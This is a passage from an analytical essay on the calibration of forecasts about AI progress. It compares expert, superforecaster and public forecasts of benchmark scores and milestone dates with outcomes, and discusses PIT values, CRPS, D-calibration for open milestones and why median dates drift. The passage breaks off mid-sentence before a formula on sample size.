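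The FrontierMath interval from 23.3% to 41.3% comes from medians of the experts' quantiles, so it mostly reflects how uncertain individual experts were. Averaging their probabilities would also have included the disagreement between experts.

We can roughly estimate how much the choice of curve matters by treating both as bell curves with the same centre. If outcomes vary as much as the averaged curve implies, the 50% intervals from the median quantiles would contain only 37% of outcomes, and the 90% intervals would contain 76%. If outcomes vary only as much as a typical expert expects, the averaged curve's 50% intervals would contain 66% of them.

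The theorem about averaging assumes that individual forecasters are calibrated. If their intervals are too narrow, the extra width from averaging could make the combined forecast better calibrated than the individual forecasts. We therefore can't choose between the two methods without knowing how the questions resolved.

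## Forecasts of benchmark scores that have been resolved

The best score for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath question was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, the research organisation whose tests decided the figure. If LEAP's question resolves at the same number, the outcome would be just under the experts' 75% quantile of 41.3%, and linear interpolation between the two nearest expert quantiles gives a PIT value of about 0.74. It would be above the public's central 50% interval, whose upper end was 35%.

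Respondents to a survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI, had forecast the same score around the start of 2025. Their median forecast was 40%, less than a percentage point from the outcome, even though they had about six months less information than LEAP's experts. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

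Even this median was close partly because errors cancelled out. OpenAI's o3 raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25% while people were still filling in the survey. Epoch AI reports that the median answer before o3 was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median answer afterwards was about 10% above it.

### Counting outcomes above the median

AI Digest asked about five benchmarks. Respondents could also add an 80% interval, and roughly four in ten did.

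| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
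| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |

Four of the five outcomes were above their median forecasts. If the medians were correct and the outcomes independent, the probability of four or more being above would be 6/32, or about 19%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts were too low.

The count also doesn't distinguish small misses from large ones. The FrontierMath score was 0.7 points above its median, a difference of a handful of problems, and the RE-Bench score was 0.03 above its median on a scale where 1 is the level of a human expert. If those two scores had been slightly lower, only two of the five outcomes would have been above their medians. On Cybench, by contrast, the median was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suggests that respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking ability because such scores would attract scrutiny.

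Since medians test only the 50% level, the count can reveal a failure of global calibration but can't establish global calibration.

Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the stated 80%. But the 684 intervals were for only five outcomes, so coverage of 87% on RE-Bench and 70% on Cybench could easily come from equally good forecasters. The OSWorld result is also in some doubt, because Epoch AI changed the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication and the appendix with the interval results still has the older figure.

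Other forecasters have instead overestimated scores. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, a question about a set of contest problems with free-form answers, the community's quartiles were 70.7%, 76.3% and 79.5%. The outcome was 69.6%, so its PIT value was below 0.25. The outcome was also below the lower quartile in Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022), a question about the reading-comprehension benchmark QuALITY. Its 36 forecasters had quartiles of 71.4, 80.6 and 89.3 for the start of 2025, and the outcome was 69.7.

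### Outcomes far into the tail

The largest misses come from forecasts of four benchmarks that Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021 through Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. In *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022), he reports that they predicted the best score on MATH would rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it rose to 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were above the forecasters' intervals, far into the upper tail of their distributions.

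The other two outcomes were less extreme. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video-recognition test and somewhat slower on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests image classifiers on images altered to fool them.

Part of the problem was that Hypermind limited the standard deviation forecasters could enter on some questions, so a curve might be narrower than the forecaster wanted. Lifland, one of the forecasters, put a 40% chance on the limit having kept the MMLU outcome out of his 90% interval. The limit doesn't explain the error on MATH, though, because he was 90% sure that 50.3% would have been above his 95% quantile even without it. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a MATH forecast without any such limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% in 2026, four years later.

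The MATH result also appeared on the day the question resolved. A day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked too high. I would therefore be reluctant to infer the size of the forecasters' bias from this question, though a good forecast made in 2021 should have allowed for a jump in the best score.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reports that the outcome was at his 41% quantile for MATH and his 66% quantile for MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, but the MATH outcome fell within their forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes machine-learning researchers as better calibrated by the second year. The resolved evidence for that is Steinhardt's two quantiles, and a forecaster whose intervals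 were twice too wide could easily have produced the same two. Steinhardt also points out that he has only two cases.

Some of the XPT's benchmark questions have resolved as well. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the analysts give the probability that experts and superforecasters assigned to "the achieved outcomes" on three benchmarks. A continuous forecast gives almost no probability to any exact score, so these figures must refer to a range. The most natural reading is the probability of a score at least as high as the one achieved. If so, we get the PIT value by subtracting from 1:

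| | MATH | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: probability | 21.4% | 25% | 43.5% |
| Experts: PIT value, if upper tail | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Superforecasters: probability | 9.3% | 7.2% | 20.1% |
| Superforecasters: PIT value, if upper tail | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

If the figures instead describe a band of scores around each outcome, the conversion is wrong and we can't recover the PIT values from them. Either way, the analysts conclude that both groups underestimated progress and that superforecasters underestimated it more.

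On the upper-tail reading, all six PIT values are above 0.5, but the experts' values are not especially surprising. Three independent, uniform PIT values would all be at least as high as the experts' lowest about 8% of the time, and at least as high as the superforecasters' lowest 0.8% of the time. The independence assumption is doubtful because the same few language models drove all three scores.

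In 2023, before the XPT questions had resolved, Steinhardt made a provisional assessment using newer Metaculus forecasts in place of the outcomes. Metaculus then gave a 25% chance that MATH would exceed the superforecasters' 95% quantile and a 50% chance that MMLU would. For the experts' 95% quantiles, the chances were 15% and 30%. If the quantiles were calibrated, each of these chances would be 5%. But both groups had given the actual outcomes more than a 5% probability, so on the upper-tail reading the outcomes stayed below both groups' 95% quantiles. The superforecasters' forecasts were still too low, but less badly than the provisional assessment implied.

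### What a good CRPS leaves open

Metaculus has scored a larger set of forecasts: 88 resolved AI questions with numerical answers, to which 1,114 users submitted 13,683 predictions. The score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which appeared earlier as the penalty in the weather simulation. After rescaling each question's range to run from 0 to 1, the CRPS of a forecast *F* with outcome *y* is

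CRPS = ∫₀¹ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*,

where 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the outcome is at or below *x* and 0 otherwise. This is the forecast's average Brier score over all thresholds *x*, so lower is better.

The Community Prediction averaged 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the range. Metaculus resampled the questions to see how much luck could change the average, and found a less than 0.1% chance that the community would do as badly as the uniform forecast. So the forecasts contain information about the outcomes.

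These forecasts could be informative and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster always puts all the probability on a single value and always misses by 9% of the range. The CRPS of each forecast is the size of the miss, so the average is 0.09, slightly better than the community's. Yet no outcome falls inside any of this forecaster's intervals, and every PIT value is 0 or 1.

The uniform forecast scored far worse than the community, but it may have been nearly calibrated on these questions. Its CRPS is 1/12 + (*y* − ½)², where *y* is the outcome's position in its range, scaled from 0 to 1. This is 0.083 for an outcome in the middle of the range and 0.333 at either end. If outcomes are spread evenly over their ranges, the uniform forecast is globally calibrated and its average CRPS is 1/6, or about 0.167, which is close to the observed 0.172.

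For the published averages, Metaculus scores the prediction at every moment while a question is open and averages over time, so a prediction that stands for two months counts twice as much as one that stands for one month. Each question's score therefore combines early forecasts with later ones made with more information. A PIT value is computed from a single forecast at one moment, so an evaluator has to choose which forecast to use.

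Metaculus also computes a second forecast, the "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to users with good records and then makes the result more confident. This improved the Brier score on yes/no AI questions from 0.207 to 0.182, but slightly worsened the CRPS on numerical questions, from 0.096 to 0.103. In a comment on the analysis, one of its authors explains that the community was already overconfident on its worst numerical questions, and that the extra confidence made those forecasts worse.

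That is weak evidence of miscalibration, because the worst-scoring questions are mostly the ones where the outcome fell in a tail, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks overconfident on those. To find out whether the intervals were too narrow, we need the PIT values for all the questions.

### Errors that cancel between kinds of question

In 2019 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament on AI progress, with prize money and 111 questions. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. Open Philanthropy's analysis calculates a PIT value for each resolved question from the Metaculus Prediction at the moment the question closed. Where lower numbers mean faster progress, the analysis reverses the scale, so a high PIT value always means that progress was faster than forecast.

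Over all 69 questions, the PIT values were consistent with a uniform distribution. Broken down by subject, they were not:

| Kind of question | Compared with the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI benchmarks | Progress was faster |
| Computing power | Progress was slower |
| Number of research papers | Growth was slower |
| Economic indicators | Growth was slightly slower, within the range of chance |

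The errors cancelled in this real case, as they did for the two invented benchmarks. A recalibration map fitted to all the questions would have changed very little and left the benchmark forecasts too low.

Distribution calibration groups forecasts by the distribution issued, regardless of subject, but the distinction makes little difference here. The number of papers on a topic and a benchmark score are different quantities, so forecasts that share a distribution almost always share a subject too. If outcomes had followed each issued distribution, the PIT values would have been uniform within every subject. They were skewed in opposite directions for benchmarks and computing power, so the forecasts can't have been locally calibrated.

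The analyst compared the benchmark questions with the other three kinds in a regression, and all three differences had *p*-values below 0.01. The tournament's questions fell naturally into these four kinds, so the split is less likely to be an accident of searching through the data. But the tests treat questions as independent, and questions about the same supercomputers or language models aren't. The analyst also doubts that some of the questions were about AI progress. One set concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. These doubts matter little for calibration, since a forecaster should get those quantities right too.

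The evidence for global calibration is weaker than it looks. The analysis uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the stated quantiles and the observed frequencies. With 69 questions, the gap has to reach about 16 percentage points before the test rejects uniformity at the 5% level. Among outcomes below the forecast median, more fell below the 10% quantile than between the 10% and 50% quantiles. For a calibrated forecaster, only a fifth would fall below the 10% quantile. If about half of the 69 outcomes were below their medians, then at least 18 were below the 10% quantile, compared with an expected seven. That gap is 16 points, close to the threshold for rejection, so the lower tails were probably too thin, even globally.

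The XPT results also differ by subject, with forecasters underestimating progress in AI and overestimating it in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Pooling these two questions with the three AI benchmarks would obscure the difference between subjects, because progress beat the median forecast on three of the five questions, which looks nearly balanced.

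In the XPT, superforecasters and experts had nearly identical accuracy scores over the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. On the AI benchmark questions, however, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes less than half the probability that experts did.

I am more cautious about finer patterns. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. In Open Philanthropy's tournament, economic indicators had grown slightly more slowly than forecast. A correction based on that tournament would have lowered the revenue forecast and made it less accurate. The difference between benchmarks and everything else may be equally unstable.

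Forecasters have underestimated scores on mature benchmarks as well as new ones. MATH in 2022, Cybench and OSWorld all started low and beat their forecasts, while SWE-bench Verified started higher and fell short. In the XPT, however, both groups of forecasters underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU, even though MATH had already reached about 50% during the tournament and MMLU was higher still.

Open Philanthropy found no tendency for log scores to worsen at longer forecasting horizons, with or without an adjustment for the kind of question, although it mostly compared horizons of under a year with horizons of about two years. Log scores reflect both calibration and sharpness, so this result doesn't show whether calibration changes with the horizon. Among AI Digest's respondents, those who expected machines to match people at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest.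 Their forecasts scored slightly worse on average, but chance could easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.39).

### Records that can only rise

For some level questions, part of the answer is known before the deadline. In late 2025, LEAP asked for the best accuracy by the end of 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. Because the question counts the best result so far, it will resolve at 33% or higher even if later models do worse on newer problems.

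The set had only 15 problems, so solving a few more looks like four years of progress in a few weeks. A reader commented that the top four models had each solved one problem and together had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' median forecast for 2026 corresponds to about two problems, so it was too low by at least three. Until the year ends, we know only that the outcome is above their median, so the PIT value is between 0.5 and 1.

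LEAP's panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes with 80% success, based on how long the task takes a human expert. In the spring of 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. That was already above the public's median and within about half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

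One forecaster was similarly surprised by a different METR measure, the horizon at 50% success. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March, her January forecast for the year already seemed clearly too conservative.

We should be careful about counting such cases before the year ends, because a record score can only rise. A year-end forecast can be proved too low by May, but it can't be proved too high until December. If half of a panel's medians are too low and half are too high, the only ones settled by summer will be those that were too low, and the panel will seem to underestimate everything. The early results from LEAP fit with earlier underestimates of benchmarks, but a fair test has to include the questions whose medians haven't been beaten yet.

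### What counts as the score

A PIT value depends on both the forecast and the outcome, and a benchmark outcome can depend on who runs the test and how. OpenAI's tests of o3 on FrontierMath gave about 25%, whereas the highest figure in Epoch AI's tests was closer to 18.7%. AI Digest's respondents saw OpenAI's figure as their baseline, but Epoch AI's tests determined the outcome. Someone who expected a gain of 20 points would have forecast 45% from OpenAI's figure and about 39% from Epoch AI's.

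The RE-Bench outcome of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks that untested newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. In that case, the median forecast of 1.1, which looks almost perfect, would have been too low.

The OSWorld scores of 24.5% at the time of the forecast and 72.6% at the end of the year are from somewhat different tests. An update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, and the maintainers have since rewritten the instructions for a tenth of them. Another tenth use live data from the web.

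Access to tools can affect scores even more. In the comments on Steinhardt's second review, a reader notes that GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH with a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs while solving a problem. The result came out shortly after the June 2023 deadline, but it raised the question of whether such a score should count. Another commenter, who had helped measure human performance on MATH, replied that the questions assumed no calculator. With one, a model can solve many contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers, so the problems no longer test mathematical reasoning.

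Under the rule against calculators, the outcome was 69.6%, just below the Metaculus community's lower quartile of 70.7%. If the code-interpreter result had arrived in time and the rule had allowed it, the outcome would have been 84.3%, well above the upper quartile of 79.5%. The forecast's PIT value would have moved from below 0.25 to above 0.75. Forecasters who were unsure which rule would apply should have given some probability to both results, which would have widened their distributions or even given them two peaks.

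## Forecasts of dates when many milestones are still open

Unlike benchmark questions, which resolve on a set day, date questions can stay open for decades. We call a date forecast *censored* if its event hasn't happened yet, because we know only a lower bound on the outcome.

Scoring only the milestones that have happened can make a calibrated forecaster seem to expect everything too late. Suppose a forecaster gave each of ten milestones a 30% chance of happening by now, and three have happened, as forecast. Those three have PIT values below 0.3, because each forecast put only a 30% probability on dates up to now. Their average is about 0.15, while calibrated PIT values should average 0.5, because the milestones that will have higher values haven't happened yet.

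### Filling in the open milestones

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) proposes a test called D-calibration that includes these censored cases. If a forecast is calibrated, its PIT value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the forecast gave a milestone a 30% chance of being reached by now and the milestone is still open, the PIT value must be above 0.3 and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. The test therefore counts the milestone as one outcome spread evenly over that range.

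In our example, each of the seven open milestones adds 1/7 to each of the seven tenths above 0.3, so each of those tenths has a count of one. If each of the three lowest tenths contains one of the three milestones that happened, every tenth has a count of one, as it should for a calibrated forecaster.

Let *c* be the probability that a forecast gave to the milestone being reached by today. A bin from *a* to *b* that lies wholly above *c* gets a weight of (*b* − *a*)/(1 − *c*), and the bin that contains *c* gets (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). With *c* = 0.75 and ten equal bins, the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 gets 0.2 and the two bins above it get 0.4 each. A chi-squared test then adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the bins and rejects calibration if the total is too large.

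Haider and colleagues prove that correct forecasts give every bin the right expected count, provided the time we stop watching doesn't depend on when the event happens. This condition usually holds for AI milestones, because we stop watching all of them today. It would fail if researchers stopped testing for a milestone because they had lost hope of reaching it. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate survival models, warns that a common version of the test isn't robust to this kind of dependence.

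The name "D-calibration" is misleading. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) expands it to "Distribution Calibration", but the test checks only whether the pooled PIT values are uniform, which is global quantile calibration. Haider and colleagues used eight medical datasets to test a method that gives every patient in a dataset the same survival curve, and it passed on all eight with the highest possible *p*-value.

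### Why the test becomes lenient

D-calibration tests whether forecasts are calibrated, but it fills in the missing probability integral transform (PIT) values for open milestones by assuming that the forecasts are calibrated. The more values it fills in, the closer the PIT distribution looks to uniform, which is the pattern expected of calibrated forecasts.

The D-calibration test can pass a forecaster despite strong evidence of miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster gave each of 39 independent milestones a 30% chance of happening by now, and none has happened. If the forecaster were calibrated, the probability of this would be 0.7³⁹, or less than one in a million. D-calibration puts nothing in the three lowest tenths of the probability scale and about 5.6 milestones in each of the other seven, compared with an expected 3.9 in every tenth. The chi-squared statistic is 16.7, which is below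 the threshold of 16.9 for rejection at the 5% level with ten bins, so the forecaster passes.

The total would be the same if we merged the top seven tenths into one bin holding all 39 open milestones. But with only four bins, the threshold is 7.8, and the forecaster clearly fails. Keeping the seven bins separate adds no information, because the method spreads the open milestones evenly across them.

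Milestones whose curves are still close to zero cause the most problems, because each adds the same amount to every bin. If we add 100 questions about events that nobody expects for decades, the total in our example drops from 16.7 to 4.7, although we have learned nothing. Haider and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

Simonsen and Waagepetersen (2025), in *A-calibration*, measured the effect in simulations. With 1,000 cases, a fifth of them censored, a D-calibration test that should reject a correct model 5% of the time did so only 1.7% of the time. It also detected fewer bad models. Their alternative compares the number of events that have happened with the number expected by now. In records of 2,982 breast cancer patients, 57% of them censored, a crude model that used only the patient's age had an average *p*-value of 0.34 under D-calibration and 0.02 under the alternative.

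Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, tested ten methods on 49 datasets and found that heavy censoring artificially improved calibration scores. They still consider the scores informative for ranking models on the same data. Two panels that forecast the same milestones could therefore be compared with each other, even when so many milestones are open that neither panel's score is reliable on its own.

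### The 2016 survey after six and a half years

The best record of resolved date forecasts for AI comes from AI Impacts' first survey, in which 352 researchers forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) took the median years that respondents gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each task becoming feasible. He scored these forecasts on whether each milestone had happened yet, so he could include the milestones that were still open.

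The survey called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore was writing about 6.5 years after the survey, so he allowed for that year and read the forecasts at 5.5 years. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, compared with about 9 that the respondents expected. Sorting his judgments by the stated probability gives this:

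| Stated chance by the cutoff | Milestones | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The total is close to what the respondents expected, but the record provides little evidence about high probabilities because only one milestone had reached its 90% date. Only eight had passed their median dates, and four of those had happened.

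Levermore reports a Brier score of 0.21. (Another copy of the analysis gives 0.19, but recomputing the score from the individual judgments gives 0.21.) He rounds each probability down to the nearest one that respondents were asked about, so a milestone between 10% and 50% counts as 10%. This does not worsen the respondents' score compared with linear interpolation between their answers, which gives about 0.22.

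Levermore finds that making all the waiting times 1.5 times longer or shorter worsens the respondents' score of 0.21, which suggests that they had the overall pace about right. He also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones once, at random, and got 0.31, which he takes as slight evidence that the respondents knew which areas would progress fastest. But a forecaster who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, for an expected total of nine, would score 0.22, only slightly worse than the respondents. They were right about how many milestones would happen, but their separate probabilities were hardly more useful than a single number for all of them.

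Part of the reason is that their errors cancelled between subjects. Levermore notes that AI progressed faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. We can put rough numbers on this using straight lines between the stated points:

| Kind of task | Milestones | Expected | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games and physical tasks | 10 | 4.1 | 1 |
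| Answering questions, writing essays and coding | 6 | 2.0 | 5 |

These groups leave out half of the milestones and were chosen after the results were known, so the contrast probably looks sharper than it is.

A later scoring should be much more informative, because by August 2027 the median dates for 28 of the 32 milestones will have passed, even with the extra year for feasibility. Levermore also left out the respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, because the first of those years was 2026.

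### The same questions in 2022

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, also graded the 2016 forecasts and at first found them astonishingly good. He counted six milestones that came earlier than their median dates and six that came later or were overdue. But all six early ones had a median of 2026, which was still in the future. He left out another 15 milestones with medians of 2024 or later that had not happened, because they could still turn out early or late. A milestone whose median is still in the future can be counted only if it came early, so the count is biased in the same way as our three PIT values.

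Alexander's main objection is based on the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions with the same wording. AI had arguably already done some of the tasks. In 2019 a program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, yet the 2022 respondents gave a median of 2027 for AI playing well enough to win that tournament. They gave 2025 for writing simple Python programs, a milestone Alexander dates to 2021.

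If those tasks had already been done, the respondents' curves gave no probability to the correct answer. Perhaps the respondents assumed that nobody would ask about a finished task and so read the question as something harder. Alexander tests this explanation with five milestones that, according to the judges he cites, ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. These tasks were unfinished when the respondents answered, but the median predicted waits were still between four and ten years.

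By his count, nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 medians and none came later. The zero is no evidence, because the earliest of those medians was 2024 and no milestone had had time to be late. The better evidence is that eight of the nine came before the date to which respondents gave a 10% chance. Out of 32 milestones, a calibrated panel would expect only about three ever to do that. (Several of the eight came from ChatGPT alone, so they are not eight separate surprises.)

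Alexander suspects that respondents choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten years, whatever the current date. Someone who does this will look well calibrated if progress happens to match that waiting time, as it may have done after 2016. This seriously weakens the 2016 score as evidence about later surveys, because a good score shows only that the stated waiting times suited that period. The 2022 answers suggest that respondents didn't shorten their waiting times when progress sped up.

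### An early gold medal

Participants in the XPT forecast the year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance. If these are the chances of a gold by 2025, the PIT values are about 0.02 and 0.09.

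The first milestones to happen always have low PIT values, so judging calibration requires knowing how many other milestones had similar chances. If superforecasters gave 2.3% to each of 43 milestones, about one of them should happen. One early gold medal is therefore compatible with calibration if nothing happened on dozens of comparable questions. If there were only a few such questions, it suggests that the superforecasters were poorly calibrated. Experts gave the outcome almost four times as much probability, so they did clearly better on this question, but a single question is weak evidence that they are better calibrated overall.

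Some of the tournament's other AI questions are open until 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts gave it 9%. Scoring the Olympiad question now and adding the others later would make both groups' forecasts of AI progress look too slow in the meantime.

### Who decides that a milestone has happened

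Levermore's 90% interval for the number of milestones that had happened runs from 7 to 15. The respondents expected about 9, so they were slightly too optimistic if the true number is 7 and far too pessimistic if it is 15. The uncertainty about the grading is larger than the apparent error in the forecasts.

Much of the uncertainty about which milestones have been met comes from the definition of feasibility. A laboratory may be able to do something without having tried, or may have done it without telling anyone. Levermore counts only public achievements, so he thinks his total is probably too low. Alexander's list matches Levermore's except that it adds writing a high-school history essay. Under Levermore's rounding, that addition would raise the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24.

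A milestone with several parts can also stay open because no one has tested a single system on all of them. Alexander describes the easier of two popular Metaculus questions on general AI, which requires a system that can pass the SAT (an American college admission test), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The system must also pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, and explain its choices to them. Different systems may manage all of these separately for years before anyone tries the whole list on one system. The date the question resolves would then depend on interest in running the test as well as on AI progress.

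One solution is to name a judge. LEAP's AGI question resolves when a majority of the panel agrees, and the XPT question uses Bostrom's opinion. This gives a definite answer, but people may take years to agree that an existing system qualifies. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2040 and three years of argument should forecast 2043, and should widen the distribution if the length of the argument is hard to predict.

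### Events that may never happen

The Forecasting Research Institute reports LEAP medians of an 80% chance of agreement on AGI before 2100 and, if that happens, a year of 2050. We took half of the 80% to get a 40% chance of agreement by 2050.

This calculation is rough because the two medians can come from different people. Here are three invented experts:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
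|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Second | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Third | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The medians of the first two columns of probabilities are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median of the experts' actual probabilities for 2050 is 25%. To get the panel's forecast right, we have to multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

The panel's 25% date is 2039, conditional on agreement before 2100. Out of 100 independent milestones with this same forecast, we should expect 20, not 25, to have happened by the end of 2039. An evaluator who expected 25 when scoring the forecasts would count five milestones as late, even though the forecasters never claimed they would happen by then.

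If an event never happens, its PIT value is never known exactly, but D-calibration can still use the forecast. For example, if a forecast gave a milestone an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and it is still open then, D-calibration spreads it over the top two tenths of the PIT range. This requires no view about what happens after 2100.

Some other methods need a complete curve. When their patients' survival curves ended before the probability of survival reached zero, Haider and colleagues extended them in a straight line to zero. This is reasonable for patients, who all die eventually, but it is a poor guide for AI milestones. Extending the LEAP forecast in the same way would make AGI certain by about 2118 and erase whatever probability the experts had given to "never".

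### Checking forecasts before anything happens

Even if every milestone is still open, the forecasts change over time, and we can check whether they change in a sensible way. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month already has a reason to raise it today. If *P*ₜ is the forecaster's probability at time *t* that a milestone will happen by the end of 2030, then a coherent forecaster has

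E[*P*ₜ₊₁ given everything known at *t*] = *P*ₜ.

In other words, the probability has no predictable drift.

The probability should still fall as time passes without the milestone or other news. Suppose that a milestone has a 30% chance of happening by the deadline, including a 10% chance of happening this year. If it happens this year, the probability rises to 100%. If it doesn't, and there is no other news, the probability falls to 20/90, or about 22%. The average is 10% × 100% + 90% × 20/90 = 30%, as the formula requires. Someone who examined only the open milestones would find that their probabilities tend to fall and might wrongly conclude that a coherent forecaster had been too optimistic.

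The median date behaves differently. Once a curve has reached height *c* without the event, the new median is the old (1 + *c*)/2 quantile, which is always later than the old median if *c* is above zero. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, shows how large the effect can be. In June 2026 it listed these probabilities for AGI:

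| AGI before | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 | 2035 | 2036 | 2037 | 2040 | 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 27% | 49% | 57% | 68% | 74% | 75% | 77% | 84% |

If we treat these separate questions as one curve, the median is early 2030. If 2028 begins without AGI and there is no other news, the median moves to the old 63.5% quantile, which is in 2033. If 2030 begins without AGI, the median moves to 2036. The median could therefore move six years later in less than four years, even if the forecasters learned nothing except that AGI hadn't happened yet.

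The median date of a forecast should move later as time passes without the milestone being reached, which Alexander overlooks when he treats an unchanging date as the ideal. He finds that the survey's predicted dates moved later by a median of three years between 2016 and 2022, and he reads this as a sign that respondents partly repeat the same waiting time. For some milestones the delay was reasonable. The 2016 respondents gave 5, 10 and 15 years as the 10%, 50% and 90% dates for a robot that can assemble any LEGO set. Conditioning on there being no such robot six years later moves the median from 2026 to about 2027, which matches the 2022 respondents' answer. The same reasoning doesn't justify the delay for poker, because that milestone had already been reached.

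We can also test whether a forecaster revises too much. For a coherent forecaster, the squared changes in a probability should add up, on average, to the fall in *P*(1 − *P*), which measures how uncertain the answer still is. A probability that goes from 30% to 50% and back to 30% has squared changes of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, but the uncertainty has not fallen. If the squared changes repeatedly exceed the fall in uncertainty across many questions, the forecaster is overreacting to news.

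These tests need many questions, because almost any single path of forecasts could come from a coherent forecaster. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for machines doing every task went from 2061 in 2016 to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the next round. The milestone stayed open the whole time, so without other news the date should have moved slightly later, but it moved 19 years earlier. The respondents may have learned that AI was progressing faster than anyone could have known in 2016, or the 2016 forecast may have been too late in a way that a careful reader could have spotted at the time. The three dates fit both explanations. Each round also had mostly different respondents, so some of the change may reflect who answered.

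To tell the explanations apart, we would need to choose in advance a rule for predicting the revisions, such as "the date will keep moving in the direction of its last change", and then see it succeed on many questions whose surprises have different causes. Forecasts of AI milestones mostly change in response to the same surprises, since one new model can move all of them on the same day.

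## How much a small, correlated set of milestones can show

Shared surprises also limit how much we can learn about calibration from a record of resolved forecasts. To see by how much, we can start with independent outcomes.

Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals contain only 75% of outcomes in the long run. If *p*₀ is the stated coverage and *p*₁ the true coverage, the number of independent forecasts we need to notice the difference is roughly

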